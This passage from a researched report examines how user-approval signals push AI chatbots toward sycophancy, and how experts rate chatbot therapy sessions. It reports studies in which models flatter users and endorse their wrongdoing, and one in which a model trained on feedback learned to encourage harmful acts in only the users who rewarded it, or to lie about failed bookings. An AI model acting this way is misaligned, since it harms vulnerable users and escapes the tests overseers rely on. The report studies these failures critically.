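With 16 drafts, the figure is 99%. If the reward model scored the question higher, the same procedure with four drafts would deliver the question 99.6% of the time. Selection amplifies whatever the reward model has learned to score highly, so the outcome depends on what people approve of.

Larger companies also change the chatbot itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT's model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Users' approval is one of these signals, alongside others such as correctness and safety. Before a release, the company also runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version, and it considers their ratings and how they use the chatbot when deciding whether to release it. Approval can therefore influence a chatbot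 both in training and when the company chooses what to release.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

User approval is a poor guide for building a mental health tool if people often approve of replies that don't serve them well. The best-known evidence that they do comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users beyond what the facts support, and first measured how often 11 language models endorsed something the user had done or planned to do.

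The prompts came from three collections. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed the person's action 48% more than human advisers, who did so 39% of the time. The second collection was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, including deception and forgery, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, matches the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it seems to be a gap in percentage points and not a ratio.

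These rates count only replies that explicitly endorsed or criticised the action, so they show how often a chatbot sides with the user when it takes a clear side. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to ordinary requests took a clear side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in an earlier version of the paper, with the same title, that the pattern held when they also counted implicit endorsement.

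The choice of human baseline is also debatable. Here it was strangers with no stake in the quarrel, and a friend might well have been kinder. Meng (2026), in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, accepted the main findings but raised questions about method and interpretation. In reply, Cheng and colleagues conceded that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. They defended theirs by arguing that many people regard AI as a neutral outsider. Therapists would be another possible baseline, but nobody has yet measured how often they endorse what their clients have done in these situations.

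### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person the community had blamed in one of four quarrels from the forum, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to be sycophantic or not. The table gives the effect of sycophancy on each outcome, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

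| Outcome | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, stated source varied (801) | Real conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
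| Intention to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Sycophancy made people feel 25% to 62% more in the right and 10% to 28% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. The effects were smallest in the live chats, perhaps because people already had firm views about their own conflicts. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 50% of those in the sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

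The first experiment also varied the tone of the reply, giving some participants a warm, informal version and others a neutral, machine-like one. Agreement changed participants' judgement, but tone made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People thought better of the reply when they believed a person had written it, but it swayed them equally in both cases.

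Most participants apparently could not tell when the AI was being overly agreeable, possibly because it seldom told them outright that they were right (Stanford, 2026). One user asked about deceiving a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that this behaviour, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as fair or objective.

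These experiments studied interpersonal conflict, not therapy, so the harm they found may not carry over to therapy. Many depressed people blame themselves for things that were not their fault, and feeling more in the right could be progress for them. Even in the live chats, nobody had established that the participants were to blame for their conflicts, so some may have had nothing to apologise for. The finding about approval seems more likely to carry over, since people also want to hear that they have behaved well when they are not in a conflict.

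Cheng and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the comparison. Their other chatbot disapproved of what the user had done, and they didn't test a neutral version, so the experiments can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism.

### Feeling understood by a program with no memory

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used one language model to make a sycophantic chatbot and a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. Some of their studies added a third that challenged the user. In an additional study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's point of view less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This suggests that criticism produced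 part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found, although the two teams measured somewhat different things.

People still preferred agreement in the fairer comparison. When 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two chatbots, those with the sycophantic one rated its emotional support higher (d = 0.54) and felt more validated (d = 0.73), but they did not rate its practical advice and new perspectives any higher (d = 0.07). In another study, 500 people talked briefly to all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it had understood them best, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say it gave objective advice.

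The longest of the studies lasted three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues had participants discuss personal problems with their assigned chatbot in 12 sessions, on topics chosen so that uncritical support might do some harm. Including a further group with no chatbot, the study had 1,364 participants. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood from the start, and the feeling grew faster than among users of the neutral one. The chatbot kept no information between sessions, so the growing sense of being understood can't have come from accumulated knowledge of the person.

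This feeling also brought little benefit. Users of the sycophantic chatbot had no better emotional well-being than users of the neutral or challenging one, and they were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The participants were members of the general public, and people in treatment might respond differently. But a company that had run only the 500-person test would have released the sycophantic version.

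Ratings from ordinary use show a similar pattern. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They used a language model to flag conversations that might distort the user's beliefs or take over personal judgements and decisions. These conversations had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, even when users had apparently come to believe something false, such as a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. But when users had acted on Claude's advice, for example by sending a former partner a message it had drafted, the share of thumbs-ups was well below average, and many of these users said they regretted it.

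Users evidently penalise bad help once they see that it was bad, but those who had adopted a false belief mostly went on believing it, so they had no reason to complain. The data are limited because people choose whether to rate, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply. Severe cases were also rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations in a separate sample of ordinary use.

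### What a model learns from approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already been through safety training and almost always behaved well. In a setting that resembled therapy, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs or stealing, and approved of replies that encouraged them to give in. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging them to do so.

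Few real clients would reward this, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of users who did to 2%. The model then learned to recognise these users from the information it had about them, and it encouraged only them and gave everyone else sensible advice. In the main version, the descriptions of the 2% implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the result did not depend on that cue. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original.

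The obvious remedies worked only in part. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harmful encouragement but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But this filtering backfired in a setting where the chatbot booked travel, where the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking.

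The researchers simulated all of these users and wrote the instructions that made some of them approve of harm. The experiment can therefore show what a model may learn if a few users approve of harm, but not how many real people would. The Claude ratings suggest that some real users approve of replies that mislead them, though that is very different from rewarding encouragement to take drugs.

### The withdrawn update to GPT-4o

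In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. OpenAI wrote that the update had validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, said that the update had relied too much on short-term feedback.

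User approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release a ChatGPT update. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that the company tested several candidate versions on users. People preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's manner thought HH was too eager to flatter and to keep the conversation going. OpenAI confirms that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, and that it released the update anyway because the users who tried it liked it. It had no specific test for sycophancy that a model had to pass before release.

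This is the clearest real case of user approval conflicting with expert judgement, and the company followed approval. But users also exposed the mistake. As soon as the update was public, many complained that ChatGPT was praising them excessively, and one mocked it by asking about a café for soggy cereal, an idea it praised as having potential. People can apparently enjoy flattery in their own conversations and still object when they see how freely the chatbot flatters. The protest worked because the flattery was conspicuous. The version that OpenAI restored was also too sycophantic, according to a later post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, yet it stayed in use.

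### Changes since 2025

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let behaviour problems block a release even when users liked the model, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The first two changes add a standard other than approval. The third may catch advice that people come to regret, but it still relies on users' approval. Most of the men who answered Joan McCord's survey thought well of the Cambridge-Somerville programme 30 years later, though it had failed to help them.

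Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when the user had pushed back against Claude's view and 9% when they had not. Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations that reproduced this kind of pressure. In training, the model produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles rather than by which one a user would like.

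To test the result, Anthropic gave new models the opening of real conversations in which older ones had been sycophantic. In relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. The company cautions that much else had changed between the two models, so the new training may not explain the whole drop. Language models also did the grading, and a model would look less sycophantic than it is if it and its grader failed to recognize the same kinds of sycophancy.

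Even so, the rates that Cheng and colleagues found can change from model to model. Their 11 models included GPT-4o, which OpenAI replaced as ChatGPT's default in August 2025 with the less validating GPT-5. Reward models also need not favour the replies that users prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. When they used it to choose the best of up to 32 replies, the share that took over the user's judgement changed little, although users' own approval had favoured such conversations.

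### What an average rating can hide

Approval is an especially poor guide to rare events. Suppose that 0.15% of conversations involve a crisis, a rate close to one that OpenAI has published for its weekly users. A new version of a chatbot handles every one of them so badly that the rating falls from five stars to one. The average rating changes by:

0.0015 × (1 − 5) = −0.006

An average of 4.600 would become 4.594. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one star, the sample-size formula for trials shows that a company would need about 440,000 ratings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in 2025, so OpenAI could collect that many. It would be harder to deal with other changes, which easily outweigh the loss. If the new version also earned one more star in 1% of the remaining conversations, its average would be 0.004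 higher than the old version's, even though it failed everyone in crisis.

This calculation assumes that people in crisis recognise a dangerous reply and give it a low rating. Some may rate it highly instead. The woman who had given away her cat was pleased when the chatbot congratulated her, and she might have found a direct question about suicide intrusive. If people like her give five stars to congratulations and three to the question, a version that never asks scores 0.003 higher than one that always does. Others may close the app without rating anything.

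How people in crisis rate replies matters because training uses the rating of each conversation, whereas a product test uses the average. The model can learn from each rating how to treat similar users. Williams and colleagues' model learned separate behaviour for 2% of users. If people in crisis rate dangerous replies poorly, training could in principle teach a chatbot to handle crises better, even if the average rating hardly changed. If they rate such replies highly, the chatbot could learn to give them to the people they endanger, again without a noticeable change in the average rating.

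### Whether approval and good care have to conflict

Defenders of the chatbots could reply that warmth and validation are part of good care, so people are right to value them. Tone made no difference to participants' judgement in Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, so a chatbot can presumably speak kindly without endorsing everything it hears. But Vecchione and colleagues cite research finding that training language models to be warm makes them substantially more sycophantic, particularly when users reveal that they are vulnerable. A developer who wants a warm chatbot therefore has to check separately whether it agrees too readily.

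A reply can also both affirm and challenge the user. Anthropic describes a user who asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. An older model changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said that the messages themselves were not clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. This reply depends on what this user had said, so it shows some understanding in the behavioural sense. It also shows that a model can be frank without being cold, though a single example chosen by the developer is little evidence of how often this happens.

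Commercial incentives are a harder problem. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to reduce sycophancy when it attracts users, and that market forces alone are unlikely to reduce it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's answer that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. That is often true, and a tool can't help people who abandon it, but return visits don't show whether a person is getting better or becoming dependent. Some of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed kept using chatbots despite worrying about dependence and one-sided validation, often because they could not afford a therapist or didn't want to burden their friends. These users also described real support, so their continued use was not clear evidence of either endorsement or harm.

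In 2025 OpenAI had incentives both to make ChatGPT safer and to make it friendlier. Public anger forced the company to withdraw one flattering update, and it also faced lawsuits and reports of users in crisis. But after GPT-5 appeared, some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The company also let customers choose a friendlier personality. In Ibrahim and colleagues' 500-person test, most people given a similar choice picked the sycophantic chatbot.

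The best of the replies is probably that developers can train on expert judgement as well as user approval. Users would still flag responses that misread their situation, while clinicians would look for questions that the chatbot should have asked. For a mental health tool, the clinicians' scores would need enough weight to keep training from favouring responses that please users by leaving something out. The scores would also need to be reliable, which depends on whether experts who read the same conversation agree about how good it was.

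## Expert ratings of chatbot therapy sessions

Researchers have begun to score chatbots' transcripts on the scales that supervisors use for trainee therapists. These scores measure skill without depending on users' approval, and raters can mark a chatbot down for failing to ask a question it should have asked.

### How experts score a session

The most common measure of competence in CBT is the Cognitive Therapy Scale, as Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues explain in *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024). Raters score each of 11 items from 0 to 6, for a maximum of 66, and a total of 40 or more counts as good competence. Six items cover general skills: setting an agenda, asking the client for feedback, understanding, interpersonal effectiveness (roughly, warmth and a professional manner), collaboration, and pacing. The other five cover skills specific to CBT: guided discovery, focusing on the thoughts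 and behaviour that matter most, choosing a strategy for change, applying techniques well, and setting homework.

Guided discovery means asking questions that let clients reach their own conclusions. If a client believes that everyone at work despises her, a therapist who simply assures her that they don't would score low on this item. One who asks what happened the last time she needed a colleague's help would score higher.

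Because the threshold applies to the total, strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. A therapist with 5 points on each general item already has 30, and needs only 2 on each specific item to reach 40. A therapist could even reach 40 with a zero for understanding, by scoring 4 on each of the other ten items. A rater would be unlikely to give those scores, since misunderstanding a client tends to spoil the rest of the session, but the total doesn't show which skill is missing. The scale also has no item for recognising danger, so a missed hint of suicide would count mainly under understanding, which is worth at most 6 of the 66 points.

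A score is also only useful if different raters would give roughly the same one. Researchers usually measure this with the intraclass correlation:

agreement = variance between sessions ÷ (variance between sessions + variance between raters + remaining error)

The result is 1 if all raters give each session the same score, and close to 0 if the score depends mostly on who gave it. By the usual convention, values below 0.40 are poor and values from 0.60 are good. The three psychologists in Iftikhar and colleagues' study mostly reached 0.60, but only 0.26 when rating the interpersonal effectiveness of human counsellors. One rater took some of the counsellors' small talk for rapport, while another thought it wasted time. The sessions also received similar scores on this item, so even minor disagreements could produce a low result.

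### A chatbot's sessions with 65 students

Arthur Herbener, who led the 2024 review of common factors, has since used this scale to test a chatbot with real users. In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues (2026) gave 65 young adults one session of CBT each with the chatbot and compared its scores with those of human therapists in earlier studies.

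*Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes chatbot sessions with university students who had mild to moderate distress, such as worry, perfectionism or a fear of giving presentations. The researchers excluded anyone with severe distress or a diagnosed disorder. The students each came in for 30 minutes and exchanged an average of 49 messages with the chatbot. A second language model monitored the conversation and the time, and steered the chatbot through getting acquainted, working out the problem, trying an intervention and closing the session. Trained graduate students scored the transcripts.

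The chatbot reached 40 points in 30 of the 65 sessions. Human therapists often miss that threshold too. They averaged 40.3 across the earlier studies, so if their scores were spread symmetrically around that average, nearly half of their sessions scored below 40. The chatbot's adjusted average was 38.1.

How the chatbot compares with people depends heavily on which human studies are in the benchmark. A negative d in this table means that the chatbot scored lower:

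| Human studies | Number | d |
|---|---|---|
| All in the comparison | 17 | −0.30 |
| High methodological quality | 6 | −0.08 |
| Medium methodological quality | 5 | +0.52 |

The overall gap must therefore come mostly from the other six studies, presumably the weakest ones. If all 17 studies count equally, the therapists in those six outscored the chatbot by about 1.2 standard deviations on average. The therapists' skill may vary that much between studies, but the raters' strictness may too.

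The difference from the six best studies was not significant. This is the fairest of the three results and the most favourable one that deserves much weight, but it doesn't establish that the chatbot was as good as these therapists. The reported p-value of .506 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.33 to 0.16, so the chatbot could be anywhere from a third of a standard deviation worse to slightly better.

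The chatbot's skills were also uneven, which its total score doesn't show. It outscored human practitioners on general skills such as showing empathy, validating feelings and working collaboratively, but had trouble identifying the student's key beliefs, guiding the student towards a discovery and adapting the intervention to the person. The skills it had trouble with depend most on facts about the particular student, so its profile resembles that of a warm chatbot with limited understanding. The resemblance is only partial, since a chatbot with no technique at all would rarely reach 40.

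Even the high marks for empathy call for some caution, because a rater may credit a chatbot with warmth for agreeing with something a good therapist would have questioned. Herbener told Dolan that challenging a client's beliefs is often important for change, so a full assessment may require new methods that account for sycophancy.

Every student had used the same program, but the quality of the sessions varied a good deal, which surprised the researchers. A gap of 2.2 points at d = 0.30 implies a standard deviation of about 7.4, so around one session in six would fall below 31 points.

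Several features of the study could have biased the comparison. The students had mild problems, which probably made the chatbot's task easier than that of many of the therapists. But the raters knew they were reading an AI's work, and in an earlier experiment the psychology students gave AI lower ratings when the transcripts were labelled. The raters also had only text, whereas the scale's designers intended it for recordings, where raters can hear a therapist's tone. No human therapist saw the students who used the chatbot, so nobody can say how far these biases cancel out. The chatbot's uneven profile is better evidence than the two-point gap, because the same raters scored both kinds of skill in the same transcripts.

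### Other ratings of whole sessions

A similar weakness appeared in a chatbot for behavioural activation, a treatment for depression in which people plan activities likely to lift their mood. In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026) built the chatbot on GPT-4o for people aged 14 to 29. They tested it on simulated users, also played by GPT-4o. The researchers based the user descriptions on four training cases, varying traits such as severity and openness to suggestions. Ten clinicians, two licensed and eight in advanced training, rated 48 complete sessions on 14 items, each scored from 0 to 6, with 3 as satisfactory.

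The average rating was 4.03, and 13 of the 14 items had a satisfactory average. The chatbot did best at assessing mood (5.42) and planning activities (4.98). It did worst at explaining how rewards keep an activity going (2.92) and at encouraging users to observe how activities affected their mood (3.02). The clinicians said it followed the protocol clearly but often failed to check whether a step suited the user. In one session, for example, it accepted an evening nap as a planned activity without asking whether a nap was a good idea.

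In the two sessions with consistently low ratings, the user went off script. One user asked broad questions about self-help, and the other kept asking, "What if that doesn't help?" The chatbot answered the questions but struggled to return to the treatment. Real patients would probably go off script more often. The clinicians rated the artificial users' difficulty at an average of only 1.23 out of 6, largely because the users agreed to nearly everything. One clinician said that patients usually begin by saying they don't know any activities they would enjoy.

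Only one clinician rated each session. When another therapist rated 18 of the sessions, agreement was 0.55, with a confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.80. A single session's score is therefore rough, though the average over 48 sessions is more precise.

The clinicians gave their highest rating, 5.90 out of 6, to the safety of the chatbot's messages. Although the descriptions of the severely depressed users included suicidal thoughts, none of these users explicitly disclosed them in a session. The clinicians may have rated every message in the transcripts correctly, but they had no way of knowing what the chatbot had failed to find out.

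Iftikhar and colleagues took 27 text sessions that trained volunteer counsellors had held with real users, and reconstructed each one with a GPT model in the counsellor's place. Three licensed psychologists rated both versions without knowing which was which. They scored the volunteers higher on relational skills, such as understanding users and involving them in the work, and the model higher on setting an agenda (3.2 points to the volunteers' 2.4). The model tended to lecture and to focus on superficial thoughts. The volunteers digressed, and sometimes missed signs of problems such as depression.

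The reconstruction probably put the model at a disadvantage. The model received messages that users had originally written to a human, so its questions could not draw out anything new, which made it hard for the model to seem collaborative. The Aarhus chatbot, by contrast, talked with live users, but its raters knew it was a chatbot. Either difference could explain why one study found chatbots weaker than people at collaboration and the other found them stronger. The different models and human comparison groups could also explain it.

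Psychiatric News' *Human Therapist Outperforms AI at Delivering CBT* (2025) reports that ChatGPT-3.5 and a psychiatrist each treated the same role-playing patient by text. Of 75 mental health professionals who read the transcripts without knowing that an AI was involved, 43% rated the psychiatrist very skilful and 16% said the same of ChatGPT. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest because much better models have replaced ChatGPT-3.5. It is still interesting that only 36% of the readers thought the experienced psychiatrist had understood the patient's inner reality, compared with 19% for ChatGPT.

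### Why short excerpts flatter the models

Models do much better when experts compare single replies. Kamber, Brogna and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Companion*, used transcripts of face-to-face acceptance and commitment therapy, a relative of CBT that teaches people to make room for painful feelings and act on their values. They had GPT-5.2 write replies at emotional moments in the sessions. Eleven experts, nearly all licensed, then compared ten of these replies with what the therapist had said, without knowing which was which. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave GPT-5.2 an average of 5.30 and the therapists 3.52. GPT-5.2 also scored higher on understanding (5.45 against 3.91) and, by the widest margin, on collaboration (5.41 against 3.28).

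The experts judged 90% of the model's replies consistent with the therapy and only 38% of the therapists'. But the transcripts came from a study in which this treatment had been highly effective. Either replies consistent with the therapy matter little for recovery, or the excerpts left out much of what the therapists did well. Kamber and colleagues favour the second explanation, and note that therapists rely on brief remarks and on gestures that a transcript doesn't record.

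Length probably accounts for part of the model's advantage. Across the 320 moments the excerpts came from, GPT-5.2's replies averaged 84 words and the therapists' averaged 30. The sessions had about 680 turns each, half of them presumably the therapist's. A therapist who used 84 words every time would speak about 28,500 words in a session, two and a half times as many as the therapist and client together spoke on average. No one would want a reply that long to every remark, but an expert who sees one reply at a time has no reason to object to its length.

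*Assessing the Effectiveness of LLMs in Delivering Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Bedi, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) quotes a role-played session in which a client said that there is always hope, but that getting through to the present generation of children can be exhausting. The therapist replied, "It's difficult to get through." GPT-4o-mini, continuing from the same point, praised the client's belief in resilience and asked which strategies had worked. The model's reply looks more substantial on paper, but it passed over the exhaustion that the therapist had acknowledged.

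A model that writes a single reply also takes over a conversation that somebody else has conducted. The human therapist has already won the client's trust and asked the questions that led to the revealing moment. In a complete session the model has to do this work itself, and its mistakes accumulate. Suppose that a chatbot seriously misreads the user in 2% of its replies. Someone who judges single replies will see a misreading once in 50 cases. In a session with 25 replies, about the number in the Aarhus study, the chance of at least one is:

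1 − 0.98²⁵ = 0.40

*All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo, August 2026) examined longer conversations. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral-Medium and DeepSeek-V3.2 each advised seven simulated people who had just learned that a relative had dementia. The models wrote 1.8 to 3.3 times as many words as the people they advised, and their average message length ranged from 276 to 587 words. They also tended to offer solutions before exploring the situation. People in acute distress can take in little at once, so the thoroughness that impresses a reader of excerpts may be a burden to them.

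This finding needs confirmation from human raters. A single judge model, GPT-5.4, scored the quality of the conversations, and another language model played the people in distress. The word counts don't depend on the judge, though, and long messages are easy to prevent. Kuhlmeier and colleagues limited their chatbot to 30 words per message, but it still accepted the evening nap. OpenAI and Anthropic have released several models since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which may perform better.

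### What a skill rating shows about understanding

The Cognitive Therapy Scale includes an item on understanding, so a good rating is some evidence, though not conclusive, that a chatbot understands its users. Raters can compare each reply with what the user has said, and they will notice an obvious mismatch. In one of Bedi and colleagues' examples, a student who had eaten nothing on a busy day was worried about exams. Mistral 7B, a small model supplied with passages of CBT guidance, offered to discuss why it might be hard to talk to the student's father that week. The mention of a father probably came from the guidance. The reply was fluent and sounded professional, but no competent rater would say it showed understanding.

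Replies that would suit almost anybody are harder to judge. A chatbot might sympathise with a worried student and suggest writing down the evidence for and against the worry. This may well be good advice, but a rater who reads only that transcript can't tell whether the chatbot chose the exercise for this student or would have suggested it to any student who mentioned worry, because the transcript doesn't show how it would reply to a student in different circumstances.

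### Tests that change the facts

One solution is to give the chatbot two cases that differ in a single decisive fact. The evening nap would make a good test. Two depressed users propose the same nap at seven o'clock, in the same words. Earlier in the conversation, one has mentioned lying awake until dawn, and the other has mentioned working night shifts. A nap will probably make the first user's nights worse, but it may be just what the second one needs. Researchers would run each case many times, because language models vary their replies, and calculate:

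sensitivity to the fact = share of replies that question the nap for the poor sleeper − share that question it for the night worker

With invented figures, three chatbots might score as follows:

| Chatbot | Questions the poor sleeper's nap | Questions the night worker's nap | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cautious | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always encouraging | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Usually follows the facts | 90% | 20% | 0.70 |

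An expert who read only the poor sleeper's sessions would rate the always cautious chatbot highest, even though its advice does not depend on how well the user sleeps. The test also needs pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the user's home town. If the advice changes just as much within these pairs, the chatbot is responding to noise.

Fonseca and colleagues' simulated users included one pair who differed only in gender and another who differed only in age (59 or 91). They have not yet reported how the advice compared within each pair. The age comparison could be revealing because a 91-year-old caring for a relative with dementia may need quite different help than a 59-year-old would.

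When a user corrects an earlier statement late in a session, raters can see whether the chatbot revises its view of that person. Suppose a man says he stopped seeing his friends because he was too tired, and the chatbot builds a plan around rest and short visits. Near the end, he admits that he owes two of them money and is ashamed to face them. The chatbot could thank him warmly for his honesty and then repeat the same plan. Raters should therefore identify which parts of the plan depended on his tiredness and check whether the chatbot changed them.

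This test needs a counterpart in which the user objects without adding new information, because a chatbot that gives way to everyone will pass any test that rewards only changing its mind. Anthropic found that Claude was more often sycophantic when users pushed back. A chatbot that understands the man should revise the plan when he mentions the debt, but keep to it, perhaps with a better explanation, when he says only that the plan sounds silly.

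A third test has the chatbot write a short summary after the session, covering what troubles the person, what keeps the trouble going and what the person has already tried. The person then marks each statement true or false. Kamber and colleagues' system already keeps a similar list of up to 100 facts about the client, which a supervising clinician can read, but their evaluation did not cover the list's accuracy.

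People readily accept vague descriptions of themselves, so the summary needs a control. In the late 1940s the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality sketch and told them that each sketch was individual. On average, they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. The chatbot's users could instead try to pick their own summary from a set of five, with the other four written by the chatbot about people with similar problems. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. To check that the chatbot had done more than copy, the researchers could also score any statement that the user had never typed but confirmed as true. This comes close to Weizenbaum's test of drawing valid conclusions from what one hears.

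There is some evidence that language models can pick up such information. In a separate experiment, Fonseca and colleagues gave simulated users detailed psychological profiles and asked four models to infer them from the conversations alone. With the best of the simulated users, the correlation between the models' average estimates and the true profiles was .78. When the researchers removed the profile from the simulated user's instructions but kept the situation and biography, the correlation fell to .41. The models could therefore infer some of the profile from the situation and biography, but they also learned something from the user's own words.

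Real people may be harder to read than characters that a language model plays, and understanding someone in the behavioural sense takes more than reading them. The models that inferred the profiles came from the same four families as the ones that answered people in distress with several hundred words. A chatbot may be able to describe a user accurately when asked and still give that user standard advice.

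### Whether adaptive performance is enough

If a chatbot passed all these tests reliably, some people would say it understood its users in every sense that matters here. This seems right for the behavioural meaning of "understood". Trainee therapists get their licences without anyone examining their mental processes, and many begin by imitating a supervisor. A chatbot that notices that one man's problem is tiredness and another's is debt, and helps each accordingly, serves them no worse for having learned to do this from text.

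The opposing view is that a chatbot can score well on a rubric through fluent imitation. Kuhlmeier and colleagues give a version of this warning when they write that clear and supportive language is not the same as therapeutic responsiveness. The designers of the rating scales could assume that the two usually go together, because a human therapist who sums up a client's dilemma in apt words has almost always followed what the client said. Raters can therefore treat a therapist's apt words as a sign of responsiveness. Language models have learned from vast amounts of text how an apt summary sounds, so apt words may be a less reliable sign in their case.

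The two views conflict less than they seem to. The warning about imitation is a strong objection to relying on a single rated transcript, but a much weaker one to relying on paired cases, because a chatbot has to do more than sound like a therapist to pass them. It has to respond differently to the night worker and the poor sleeper. If it kept doing so with new facts in new combinations, calling its responses imitation would no longer identify a fault that could harm a user.

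However, any set of tests is finite, and developers may train a model on the published ones. Even if a chatbot handled 100 independent and unfamiliar pairs correctly, its true failure rate could be as high as 3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), and higher still for kinds of people the testers had not thought of. People who worry about imitation are often worried about these cases, and this worry is reasonable. We know from experience roughly which mistakes to expect from an otherwise competent human therapist. We have much less experience with chatbots, so a good average is weaker evidence of how they will treat an unusual user.

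For now, the argument about perfect performance is hypothetical. Neither the Aarhus study nor the behavioural activation study used paired cases, so they can't show how sensitive either program was to a decisive fact. But the ratings in both studies are lowest roughly where a lack of understanding would show.

### Linking the rating to the user's later state

A skill rating describes a session and does not show how the user fared afterwards unless the researchers measured that too. Most of these studies had no user outcomes to measure. Kuhlmeier and colleagues used simulated users, and the clients in the transcripts that Kamber's and Iftikhar's teams used never received the models' replies. Herbener stresses that observable skill in delivering therapy is different from clinical effectiveness.

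Evidence from human therapists can't tell us how a chatbot's rated skill relates to its users' improvement, since therapists' rated competence predicts their clients' improvement weakly at best. *A Theoretical Framework of the Processes of Change in Psychotherapy* (Herbener and Damholdt, 2025) points out that little is known about how therapy from artificial agents produces change. The link between skill and outcome could be stronger for chatbots than for people, or it could be absent.

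Researchers running a trial of a therapy chatbot could investigate the link between skill and improvement at modest cost by having experts rate a sample of its sessions. The most recent review gives two estimates of this correlation for human therapists, the higher of which is .17. If the correlation were the same for the chatbot, a trial with about 270 users would have an 80% chance of detecting it. Everyone would use the same chatbot, so differences between therapists in personality or caseload could not distort the result.

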